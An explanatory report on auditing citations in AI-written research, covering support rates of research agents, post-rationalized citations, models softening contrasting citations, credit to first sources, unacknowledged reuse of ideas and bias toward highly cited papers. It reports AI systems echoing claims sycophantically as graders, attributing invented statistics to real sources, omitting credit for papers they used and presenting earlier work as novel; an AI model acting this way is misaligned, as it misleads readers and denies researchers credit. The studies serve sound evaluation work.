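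Kappa also doesn't show which way a grader errs. Li and colleagues warn that a model grader may be sycophantic and echo the claim's framing without testing it, which would inflate support rates. A model might also grade a famous paper from memory without using the passage it was given. To prevent this in their own test set, Li and colleagues gave several strong models each paper's title, authors, venue and year, and kept the paper only if every model failed all ten questions about its contents.

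A second model can catch some of these mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), AI agents checked claims independently, then each compared its verdict with another agent's and decided again. The revised verdicts were more accurate than those of single agents. Weaker agents reviewing stronger ones did about as well as stronger agents reviewing weaker ones, which suggests the gain came from pooling evidence.

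### Support rates in AI-written reviews and reports

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on a benchmark of 2,967 expert-written questions and 208 long answers in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while GPT-4o hallucinated 78 to 90 percent of its citations. Experts also preferred the answers of a small OpenScholar model to expert-written ones 51 percent of the time, and 70 percent when OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o. But preference is a poor measure of whether the cited works support the text, because an unsupported sentence can seem just as clear and useful as a supported one. Asai and colleagues caution that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis (Nature Asia, 2026).

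Examining a single review closely can reveal problems that an average hides. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined an AI-written review of how training one limb strengthens the other. The review had 62 citations, and the specialists found miscitations, too few references and several sentences without any. The model relied on other people's summaries of the research and sometimes listed copies of one article on different websites as separate works.

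Published support rates for research agents, which search the web and write long reports, range from 7 to 94 percent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity.

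Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the linked pages were on topic. But the rate at which pages supported the facts in the claim ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent, compared with 77 for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, compared with 59 for GPT-5.2. These rates are probably somewhat too low, because the grader counted uncertain cases as failures and the rule for matching references to claims applied one reference to several sentences.

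When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, although more than 92 percent of the pages were still on topic. They suggest that the models lose track of which source contained which fact. Another possibility is that models make more specific claims after reading more, and specific claims are harder to support. GPT-5.4's decline occurred mostly below 10 calls and above 100, and its rate stayed between 35 and 46 percent within that range.

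Three open-source agents that Hirsch and colleagues tested on 20 questions are at the bottom of the range, with citation recall of 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that have references supporting them. A sentence that needs a reference but has none lowers recall, but measures based on claim-citation pairs exclude it. In a separate run of AI-Q on 50 questions, recall was 64.5 percent, while precision, roughly the share of references that support their sentences, was 87.6 percent. The choice of measure can therefore make the same reports look mediocre or fairly good, and it probably accounts for much of the spread between studies.

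The two weakest agents failed for different reasons. Some of MS-Agent's references pointed to its own internal notes, so a reader could not follow them to a source. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly attributed invented statistics to real sources. It still scored about as well as MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality, so a good quality score doesn't guarantee that the citations are sound.

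Combining documents seems to cause many of the errors. In AI-Q, excerpts from single documents had errors 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent of sentences in notes that drew on several documents. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the report-writing agent the excerpts instead of the notes, precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent and recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain in recall could be noise.

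It also matters which claims models leave uncited. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people and models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which needed a citation more. Most models chose sentences with numbers or people's names less often than people did, by as much as 23 percent for numbers and 20 percent for names. GPT-5 and Claude came within about 2 percent of the human rate for numbers. Numbers and names are easy to get wrong, so an auditor reading uncited sentences should start with the ones that contain them.

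### Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

Even when a cited document supports a claim, the model may not have got the claim from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model was given the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. They give the example of a model that already knows the capital of Germany, writes "Berlin", and then looks for a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. They call this post-rationalization. The finished text looks the same either way, so grading it can't show whether a citation is faithful or post-rationalized.

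Experimenters can look for post-rationalization by changing or removing a source and checking whether the output changes. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, five passages and a question, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

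The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57 percent in a much larger model, but without comparing altered passages with unaltered ones. Khan and Bhuyan show why that comparison matters. When they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the added words, the figure was 100 percent by design, so the high rate does not show that the added words attracted citations.

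Rewarding a model for correct final answers did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two had rates close to the original model's, and the third was slightly worse on all four question sets. The experiment could detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

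This test detects only one symptom. A model that answers from memory and then picks the best-matching article will pass if the four planted words don't change its choice. A model that follows the planted words may be citing carelessly, but it hasn't necessarily ignored the original source, since the altered passage now contains part of the answer.

Dassen and colleagues measured activity inside two small Llama models as they wrote reports from up to 15 documents. In these reports, 93 of 301 citations by the smaller model and 107 of 572 by the larger were unsupported. As a model produced each reference number, the researchers measured the activity of its attention layers, which bring in information from the documents, and of its feed-forward layers, which supply much of its stored knowledge. Correct citations tended to come with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers. Drawing on memory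 therefore often accompanied good citations, contrary to the common view that it mainly causes bad ones. A high support rate is thus little evidence that a model relied on the works it cites.

A source that supports a claim is enough for a reader who only wants to verify it, but that source may not be the one that deserves credit. A model may have learned an idea from one team's paper in training and then cite another team's paper that appears in its search results.

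### How models change the tone of citations

Support measures whether a source backs a sentence, but writers also cite work to disagree with it. Liu and colleagues tested whether models do this as often as people. They took 1,746 papers from the 2025 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences and hid the 63,944 sentences that contained citations, one at a time. Six models had to write a replacement for each and name as many works as the original had cited. The models received the sentence on either side of the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers appeared online after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences.

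Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each human or AI sentence by its purpose. The input did not identify the cited work. A supporting citation draws on evidence or methods that agree with the citing paper. A contrasting citation names a rival approach, a conflicting finding or a method that the citing paper improves on. A mentioning citation gives background. In the human sentences, 19 percent of citations were contrasting, compared with 10.7 to 17.2 percent in the models' sentences. Supporting citations made up 21 percent of the human citations. Five of the six models had a higher share, and GPT-5.1 had the highest at 41 percent.

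The models turned 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the contrasting human sentences into supporting ones, but only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of the supporting sentences into contrasting ones. Only 35 to 51 percent of the contrasting sentences stayed contrasting. The models were especially uncritical in discussion sections, where human authors disagree with other work more than they do on average, but they were much more critical than people in limitations sections.

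The model judge's labels are good enough to show the direction of the change but not its exact size. Three people labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the model judge matched their majority view 73 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. The paper describes the labels as unvalidated in its limitations section, even though it reports this check in its appendix. A second model judge did worse, with a kappa of 0.39, but found an even lower share of contrasting citations in the AI text. The best evidence comes from human labels of 77 sentences that GPT-5.1 had rewritten. By majority view, contrasting citations fell from 26 to 18 percent and supporting ones rose from 37 to 55 percent. The fall is only about six sentences, but all three people saw a change in the same direction.

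A more serious objection is that the models had little context. An author who criticizes a rival method has usually read about it and often tested it, whereas the two neighbouring sentences given to a model may not even reveal that there is a dispute. Liu and colleagues tried giving GPT-5.1 more context on 600 of the gaps, a third of which had originally held contrasting sentences. The share of contrasting sentences it wrote was 10.0 percent with the adjacent sentences, 10.4 percent with the full paragraph and 10.9 percent when the paper's abstract was added. Live web search didn't help either. A lack of nearby context is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model never received the paper's own results or an author's instructions about what to criticize. The experiment measures what models write by default, and a researcher who tells a model to challenge a particular paper may get a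 different result.

Purpose also affected which works the models chose. The human citations provide the baseline:

| Purpose of human citation | Share of citations | Typical citation count of cited work | Typical age of cited work | Average coauthor distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 583 | 2.9 years | 3.31 |
| Contrasting | 19% | 322 | 2.3 years | 3.45 |
| Mentioning | 60% | 670 | 3.1 years | 3.43 |

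People tend to disagree with recent, less famous work. The models favoured popular papers most when supporting a point, choosing works with up to 4.5 times as many citations as people chose for the same purpose. The popularity gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models cited less popular work than people did. The age gap was widest for contrasting citations, where the models chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. According to the abstract, both gaps were largest for contrasting citations, but the results show this only for age. The models also chose papers by smaller teams, especially when giving background.

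These comparisons leave out references that the researchers couldn't find in a bibliographic database. They found 87 percent of the human references but 40 to 82 percent of the models', depending on the model. Models probably garble obscure titles more often than famous ones, so leaving out the references that couldn't be found would make the models' choices look more popular than they were. But the pattern by purpose remained when Liu and colleagues kept only the 12,556 gaps for which every model and the human authors had at least one reference in the database.

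The last column of the table measures social distance. Liu and colleagues linked 2.1 million researchers in a network by the papers they had written together, then counted the steps between citing and cited authors. A direct coauthor is one step away. Human citations averaged 3.40 steps and the models' 3.65 to 3.89. People cited themselves or a direct coauthor 7 to 10 percent of the time, most often in support of a point, while no model did so more than 1.6 percent of the time.

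This could make citation fairer, since authors may favour their friends. But the prompt didn't name the citing paper's authors, so the models had little chance to favour anyone's colleagues. An author's nearest colleagues also often work on the same problem, and a paper that builds on the team's earlier work should cite it. The distances cover only about a quarter of the human citations and 15 to 26 percent of the models', because many authors had no traceable connection in the network.

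### When the citations are sound and the summary is wrong

One of the replacements shows how a citation change can remove a dispute from a text. A paper on AI agents that cooperate with people had cited a study to show that language models fail at functional theory of mind, meaning that they don't use their reasoning about other minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence about models showing "emergent Theory of Mind-like capabilities" and cited another paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. That paper is real, and its title alone suggests that it supports the new sentence. An auditor would have no reason to fail the new sentence and its citation, even though the human author's objection is gone.

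The same thing can happen across a whole review. Suppose four papers find that larger models are more sycophantic, three find no such trend, and a review cites the four for the trend and the three only for their test questions. All seven pairs would be graded as supported, but a reader would think the trend is settled. To catch this, an auditor has to know which questions are in dispute, list the papers on each side and check whether the review reports both positions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should make this easier by recording how each piece of evidence relates to a claim and by displaying contradictions.

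A low count of contrasting citations is a warning sign that takes less work to check. At the human rate that Liu and colleagues found, about 30 of the 160 pairs in the invented review would be contrasting, and at the lowest model rate, about 17. But the human rate comes from conference papers, whose writers have their own method to defend against rivals. People writing literature reviews usually don't, so a lower count may be normal in a review. Liu and colleagues did not measure the rate in human-written reviews.

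## Checking that credit goes to the first source

When the invented review credits a well-known 2024 paper with a test that came from an earlier workshop paper, the citation passes both earlier checks. The 2024 paper exists, the review lists its authors correctly, and the paper contains the test.

If the 2024 paper cites the workshop paper, the auditor can find the workshop paper through the reference list. Otherwise, the auditor may have to search for the idea without knowing what its inventors called it.

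### Why first sources are hard to establish

The name attached to an idea is poor evidence of who had it first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half in jest, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and he credited "Stigler's law" itself to Merton. People often call the bell curve the Gaussian distribution, though Abraham de Moivre published it more than 40 years before Gauss was born. A language model learns whichever names people use. Calling the curve "Gaussian" is fine because that is now its usual name, but writing that Gauss discovered it denies de Moivre credit.

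The first source can also depend on how the idea is worded. Many people credit backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which made the method popular. Paul Werbos had proposed it for neural networks earlier, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method for computing derivatives in 1970. A sentence about computing the derivatives should credit Linnainmaa, while one about how networks learn useful internal representations could reasonably credit the 1986 paper.

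Sometimes two people deserve the credit. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and a test that accepted only one of them would mark correct answers wrong. In other cases, specialists disagree about who deserves credit. Merton argued in a 1957 paper that scientists fight over priority because science rewards originality so heavily, and that even modest people do it. An auditor should therefore avoid asking specialists to judge ideas that they or their close colleagues claim.

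Citing a later work is often proper. Citing a textbook or review for background, for example, doesn't imply that it came first. It is a problem when a sentence credits the review's writers with introducing an idea, or explains one team's invention and cites only the review. Many sentences fall between these cases, so an auditor needs a scoring rule before starting.

Software has trouble with this check too. According to *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), searches by meaning often miss earlier work that uses different terms. The paper's system compares a manuscript's claimed novelties with about 32,000 earlier ones from papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, arranged by theme and date. It also searches the manuscript's references and the works those references cite. Its reports on 50 ICLR submissions scored 9.30 out of 10, compared with 8.18 for OpenAI's GPT-5 DeepResearch. But the score comes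 from a checklist of qualities such as completeness and depth, and it doesn't measure how often the system finds the true first source. The ICLR collection starts in 2017, so both searches could easily miss an idea from a 1995 psychology journal.

### Building a first-source test

The auditor begins by listing ideas and asking specialists separately who first published each one. The test includes only the ideas on which they agree. The auditor also records a precise description of each idea, the date, and the passage that sets it out, because preprints change between versions.

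Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, prepared cases similarly for a related experiment. Each case had a central technical idea, an earlier paper that had established it, and a control paper on the same topic that had not. A model drafted 376 candidates, and the team compiled evidence for 62, finalized 32 and used 30 in its first round. Each case needed only an earlier paper, not the earliest, so testing for the first source would take more work.

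Restricting the test to settled cases probably overstates the model's accuracy. If specialists agree on an idea's history, other papers have probably repeated that history many times, so the model has had many chances to learn it. The test also needs ideas whose first source is less famous than some later work. Otherwise a model could score well by always naming the most famous paper.

Next, the auditor asks for a summary without mentioning credit, for example "Explain how researchers measure sycophancy." The auditor saves the question "Who invented these measures?" for later, because the test is whether the model credits the first source without being prompted. If the summary omits that source but the model names the right paper when asked directly, the model could identify the source and left it out.

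Each idea gets one of three scores, depending on whether the text credits the first source, only a later work, or no one. In the invented review, specialists agree on the first source of 20 ideas. The review credits the first source for 11 of them (a first-source rate of 55 percent), only a later work for 6 (a displaced-credit rate of 30 percent), and no one for 3. Because 20 ideas is a small sample, the 95 percent interval for the first-source rate in similar reviews is wide, at about 34 to 74 percent.

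The review credited a source for 17 of the 20 ideas, and for 11 of those 17, or 65 percent, it credited the first source. A developer could raise that percentage by making the model omit doubtful credits, so the auditor should also report the rate for all 20 ideas. The overall rate can also hide a bias toward highly cited work. Suppose the first source is also the most cited work for 8 of the 20 ideas, and the review got all 8 right. It then credited the first source for only 3 of the other 12.

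A sentence counts as crediting the first source if it cites that source, even alongside a later work, or if it cites either of two independent discoverers. If the review cites the right paper under the wrong authors' names, that error has already been counted in the earlier check on details. A survey counts as a later work if it is the only reference for a particular team's idea, but the auditor should note whether it names the first source. If it does, readers can find the original in one more step, although the survey still gets the citation.

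A model may credit a later paper because it explains the idea better, not because its author is famous. To test for the effect of fame, the auditor can give the model short descriptions of the early and later papers, with their dates, and ask for a summary of the idea. In one version, the early paper carries a famous researcher's name and the later paper an obscure one. In the other, the auditor swaps the names and changes nothing else. If the model credits whichever paper has the famous name, the name changed the answer. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which He (2025) applied the same principle to men's and women's names. The models preferred references with male authors.

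The swap works best with little-known papers or rewritten abstracts, because a model may recognize a famous paper whatever name is on it. It also needs more than 20 ideas. If the swap changed the credit for 5 ideas, each time in favour of the famous name, this could be chance. Even if names made no difference, 5 changes would all go the same way about 6 percent of the time.

### What quotations can show

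Berman and colleagues ran a similar test on quotations, whose authors are usually easier to establish than the inventors of ideas. They built two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each, all 5 to 30 words long, and discarded any that their source collection listed under several authors. They also balanced the sets so that authors in different demographic groups were about equally famous, measured by the number of Google results for their names. When they checked 200 attributions by hand, they found two errors.

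With a direct prompt, the model had to identify who wrote the quotation. With an indirect prompt, it had to briefly summarize the context in which the quotation was written, so that it could choose whether to mention the author. Eleven models answered without web search, and all but one had reasoning switched off.

Most answers to the direct prompt were wrong. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author only about a quarter of the time on the set balanced by race and gender, and at least six of the eleven models scored below 10 percent on both sets. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame. Even with fame balanced, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group on the set balanced by race and gender.

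GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.7 percent with the direct prompt to 13.0 percent with the indirect one. Kimi-K2.5 had done worse than GPT-5.1 with the direct prompt but did better with the indirect one, at 16.4 percent. Whether a model knows who wrote something therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will mention the person.

Berman and colleagues use the term suppression for leaving the author out. They measure it in two ways:

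*S*(omit) = Pr(the answer names no author, given the indirect prompt)

*S*(evid) = Pr(the answer doesn't name the true author, given the indirect prompt and a text that identifies the author)

For the second measure, the researchers added five quotations with their authors to the prompt, always including the quotation in question. Across the four race and gender groups, GPT-5.1 failed to name the true author 47–64 percent of the time without this help and 3.6–4.6 percent of the time with it. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, fell from 71–82 percent to 15–26 percent.

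The size of this drop suggests that much of the omission came from ignorance, for which "suppression" is a harsh word. A model that doesn't know who wrote a line does better to name nobody than to guess. The published rates imply that GPT-5.1 named a wrong author for about 60 percent of quotations when asked directly, but for only about 29 percent when asked for context, so the indirect prompt roughly halved the false credits along with the correct ones. The failures that remained when the prompt included the author's name are better evidence of a credit problem, although that measure also counts answers with a wrong name.

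The instructions probably also encouraged the models to omit names, because they limited answers to one sentence and ruled out repeating the quotation. A literature review has far more room for names.

The comparison of direct and indirect prompts applies to ideas as well as quotations, as does the warning that models may leave out a source they could name, but the percentages don't. Ideas should be harder to attribute, because a scientific idea appears in many wordings and may have several inventors, whereas a quotation has fixed wording and normally one author. But scientists, unlike people who repeat popular quotations, usually cite a source when they use its idea, so a model's training data will often contain the idea and the credit together.

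### Tracing which papers shaped an idea

A model can also use a paper without naming it. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, tried to measure this by removing papers. They gave open-weight models the titles and abstracts of eight papers on a machine learning topic and asked for a research idea with a motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan.

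They then took away one paper at a time. The model did not write a new idea after each removal. Instead, it processed the finished text again, and the researchers measured how far its predictions for each next word had shifted. The influence of paper *k* on one part of the idea is

*A*(*k*) = average of JS(*p*, *p*₋ₖ) over the words in that part

where *p* is the model's set of probabilities for the next word with all eight papers present, and *p*₋ₖ is the same set without paper *k*. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the eight papers shared 100 percent of the influence on each part.

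In 79.3 percent of ideas, one or two papers had the top influence scores across all four parts, and in 39.5 percent a single paper led every part. The scores correlated moderately with human ratings of each paper's contribution (0.454), while the human raters correlated less with one another (0.360). People evidently disagree about what counts as influence, partly because one paper may supply the problem and another the method. Because the human ratings are so uncertain, the comparison doesn't show that the scores are better than human judgment.

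The researchers also asked the models which papers they had used. For 77.6 percent of idea parts, the model's list included the paper with the highest influence score. Some of that agreement occurs because certain papers are popular choices for every idea. When the researchers swapped in the model's list for a different idea based on the same eight papers, the figure was 53.0 percent. Self-reported sources therefore contain real information about a particular idea, but omit the top-scoring paper for more than a fifth of the parts.

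One omission looks like a clear failure to give credit. GLM-4 proposed a method based on "Indra representations", and one of its eight papers, *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, described exactly that. The paper had 82.7 percent of the influence score for the approach, yet GLM-4 listed three other papers instead. Another mismatch is trivial. Two papers scored 36.73 and 36.63 percent, and the model reported only the one with the lower score.

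The method has a serious weakness as a way to assign credit. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever came first in the prompt received 21.7 to 34.5 percent of the influence, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5 percent, and no other position averaged more than 16.4 percent. The model may really have relied more on the first paper, but a paper's position in the prompt is no reason to give it more credit for an idea.

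The scores also cannot identify a first source. All the papers in the collection dated from 2026, so an older paper that introduced the idea could not be assigned any influence. A high-scoring paper may have borrowed the idea. Wang and colleagues accept that their scores don't establish where ideas originated.

This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Search logs offer a rougher record for commercial systems. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, examined about 14,000 conversations with models that could search the web. They define the attribution gap as the difference between the relevant pages a model reads and the pages it cites, and report that models frequently answer without crediting pages they have read.

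### Unacknowledged reuse in AI-written research

Missing credit does more harm when a text presents somebody else's idea as new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for such cases in 50 AI-generated research documents. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs and writes up its own experiments. The other 40 came from a research agent by Si and colleagues. In an earlier study, human judges had rated that agent's ideas more novel than those of human researchers.

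Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts chose documents close to their own specialties and often spent more than an hour on a single document. They gave the highest score, 5, to a document whose method matched that of an earlier paper point for point, and a 4 to one that borrowed a significant part of its method. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

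The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent). Including cases they had not confirmed raises the share to 36 percent. The 95 percent interval for the confirmed share is about 14 to 37 percent, which doesn't account for how the experts selected documents.

The automated tools they tested, including Turnitin and OpenScholar, were inadequate at catching deliberately plagiarized ideas, mainly because the tools couldn't find the source. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting plagiarism by AI, lists several entries built to retrieve sources.

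A peer reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's study objected that it had no human-written papers for comparison and that telling experts to presume plagiarism could bias them. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people find more bugs in a program when they assume it has some, and that others can then confirm the bugs objectively. For comparison, they had a model search old peer reviews of human-written papers for complaints of plagiarism. It found complaints about 0.8 percent of papers at ACL 2017, 1.8 percent at NeurIPS 2017, 6.3 percent at ICLR 2017 and 5.3 percent (one of 19) at CoNLL 2016.

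Their defence of the instructions is convincing, but it undermines their comparison. If experts overlook reuse unless told to look for it, ordinary peer reviews will miss much of the reuse in human papers. The difference between 24 percent and the human rates is therefore partly due to the experts searching harder than ordinary reviewers do. Sakana's team made a related objection, that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors.

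Another reason to treat the 24 percent figure with caution is that Gupta had already examined 10 of the documents in early exploratory work and scored 6 of them at 4 or above. If all 6 kept those scores after the source authors responded, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate for the other 40 documents is 15 percent. The agents also date from 2024. The study is good evidence that AI systems can reuse ideas without credit in ways that reviewers miss, but it doesn't reliably show how often today's systems do it.

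Du and colleagues tested whether models would give credit if they had seen the right paper. They had Qwen, GLM and Kimi models write research proposals, giving them an excerpt from either the earlier paper that had established the central idea or a control paper. The excerpt from the earlier paper made no clear difference on an automated measure of excessive novelty claims.

Human annotators then read 175 of the proposals whose writers had the earlier paper in view. In 137, the writer recognized that the paper was relevant, but only 61 proposals correctly credited it with the idea. In 71, the writer claimed a different part of the design as new, and in 37 of those the same earlier paper had already covered that part too. One proposal in the study introduced a "Token-Level Max-Sum retriever", which compares each word of a query with the words of a passage and adds up the best matches. ColBERT,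 an established search method, already works this way.

The result rules out poor search as the only cause of missing credit, at least for these models. More explicit instructions helped when Du and colleagues had a model revise 240 proposals that needed correction. Revision fixed 11.7 percent with no added evidence, and 39.1 percent when the model received the earlier paper and a statement that the paper had established the idea. A procedure that first compared each claim with passages from the paper, and then edited only the affected sentences, fixed 72.2 percent. But somebody had already found the right paper and told the model what it proved. In the invented review, the auditor still has to do that work for the 9 ideas without proper credit.

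Mossel calls this kind of reuse "automated plagiarism" because the way the model generates text leaves out the credit, whether or not the researcher intends it. He argues that outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced it unless developers release searchable training data. The difference matters for claims about what models can discover, but much less for credit, because a scientist who independently rediscovers a published result is still expected to cite it. A first-source test therefore doesn't need to establish whether the model copied.

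### Leaving attribution to researchers

In a February 2026 letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Radu and Rocher argue that researchers must remain responsible for every claim in a text that a model helped to write, and for saying whose idea it was. They reason that a language model is not an author and can't be accountable for the choices of its developers and users. According to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), a later commentary in the same journal also places the responsibility on scientists. Mossel argues from the same principle that researchers should check whether a model's result, or a close variant, already exists before claiming it as their own.

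Even if a model credited the first source 99 percent of the time, somebody would have to answer for the remaining errors. The people who sign the paper are the obvious candidates because they can correct the text, explain their choices and face sanctions.

Whether researchers should also do the attributing themselves is an empirical question, and there is less evidence on it. The studies by Du, Berman and their colleagues give good reasons not to trust a model's first draft, but neither tested human authors the same way. Human authors also overlook original sources, as Stigler's law suggests. If a model with good search found first sources more often than people do, a responsible author would use it.

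Making researchers responsible for the errors also doesn't mean they will catch them. People often use a model for help with a field they don't know well, so they would find it hard to notice that it has credited a famous paper with an obscure one's idea. Gupta and Pruthi's experts were reading in their own specialties and had been told to be suspicious, yet they often needed more than an hour per document. At an hour per idea, checking the 20 ideas in the invented review would take half a working week.

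## Measuring the preference for highly cited papers

A list of references can favour famous work even if every reference passes the earlier checks. To test for this, the auditor of the invented review looks up how many citations each of its 97 real references had already received. The 3 fabricated ones have no counts. The result depends on how the auditor summarizes the counts and, usually more, on what they are compared with.

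### Medians, logarithms and top-decile share

A simple average is a bad summary of citation counts because a few papers have enormous ones. Among the 692 papers on bias in AI that *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers, the median count is 9 and the mean is 93.5. Researchers therefore often compare medians:

*R* = *M*(model)/*M*(baseline)

where *M* is the median citation count of the papers in each list. They also compare average logarithms:

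*D* = mean of ln(*c* + 1) in the model's list − mean of ln(*c* + 1) in the baseline list

where *c* is a paper's citation count, and the added 1 keeps uncited papers in the calculation. Raising *e* to the power *D* turns the difference back into a ratio, so a *D* of 1.1 means that the typical paper in the model's list has about three times as many citations.

These two measures can disagree. Suppose a human list has five papers with 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 citations, and a model's list replaces the last one with a paper that has 16,000. The median is still 40, so *R* is 1 and doesn't reflect the change. The ordinary mean rises 52-fold because of that one paper. Averaging on the log scale gives a rise of about 2.5-fold, which describes the change more sensibly. Liu and colleagues used logarithms in this way to compare the popularity of the papers that models and people cited.

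The third measure is the top-decile share:

*T* = citations that go to the top tenth of papers/all citations

Researchers rank the papers either by the citations they had before the test or by the citations they receive during it. The first ranking measures popularity, and random choice gives an average share of 10 percent. The second measures concentration, meaning how much the choices favor the same few papers, whether or not those papers are famous. Random choice then gives more than 10 percent, because some papers are chosen more often by chance and the ranking puts them at the top. For example, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration among papers whose citation counts the models couldn't see, and found shares of 23.3 to 30.2 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for random choice. Comparing those shares with 10 percent instead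 would exaggerate the effect.

### Adjusting for field and age

Papers collect citations over time, so a model that favors older papers will seem to prefer highly cited ones even if it chooses at random among the papers from each year. Fields also differ in how much their authors cite, and *LLM-Metrics* (2026) lists these differences among the well-documented biases of citation counts. A model that drew more of its references from biology than from mathematics could look biased toward highly cited papers for that reason alone.

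The usual correction divides a paper's count by the average for its field and year:

*c*′ = *c*/(average count of papers from the same field and year)

Suppose a 2016 paper has 100 citations and the average for its field and year is 50, while a 2024 paper has 40 citations and the average is 4. Dividing each count by its average gives adjusted counts of 2 and 10, so the newer paper is more popular for its age. Researchers can also use a paper's percentile within its field and year, or count only the citations it received in its first five years. Raw counts are still worth reporting because a preference for old classics takes attention from new work, whatever the cause of that preference.

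### Choosing a baseline

For the invented review, the auditor assembles a candidate pool of 400 relevant papers and ranks them by adjusted citation count. Of the review's 97 real references, 35 are among the 40 most cited papers in the pool, a top-decile share of 36 percent.

If the model had chosen at random from the pool, about 10 of its references would have been to those 40 papers, and almost always between 5 and 15. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the actual count of 35. But people who wrote reviews on the same topic from the same pool gave 22 percent of their references to these papers. The model's share was 26 percentage points higher than expected from random choice, but only 14 points higher than the human share. Nearly half of the model's apparent bias relative to random choice is therefore a preference that people share.

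The maximum share also depends on the length of the reference list. A list names each paper once, so a list of 97 can include at most the 40 top papers, a share of 41 percent, while a list of 30 could reach 100 percent. Auditors therefore shouldn't compare shares between lists of very different lengths. The review is already close to its maximum. It cites 35 of the 40 top papers (88 percent) and 62 of the other 360 (17 percent), so a top paper is about five times as likely to appear as one of the others. In a human review of the same length, it would be about two and a half times as likely.

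The accuracy of a random baseline depends on the pool of papers the auditor draws it from. If the pool includes papers that have little to do with the topic, most of them will be obscure, and the model will look biased for leaving them out. The bias will look too small if the auditor builds the pool from a search engine that sorts by citations, because the obscure papers will be missing.

Instead of using the pool, some researchers compare a model's references with all papers in the field. This baseline is the easiest to find and the most misleading, because most papers in a field are irrelevant to any particular text, and human authors don't choose from them at random. For example, in Naser's March 2026 audit of ten models, the median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano. Naser compares these with field medians of 50 to 100, which would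 give the models' references roughly 4 to 23 times as many citations as the typical paper.

Naser doesn't give a source for the field medians. A bigger problem is that half of the reading-list prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the rest asked for the most significant recent advances. A good librarian would also answer such requests with highly cited papers. The audit shows that models name famous work when asked for it, but it is weak evidence that they prefer famous work more than people do.

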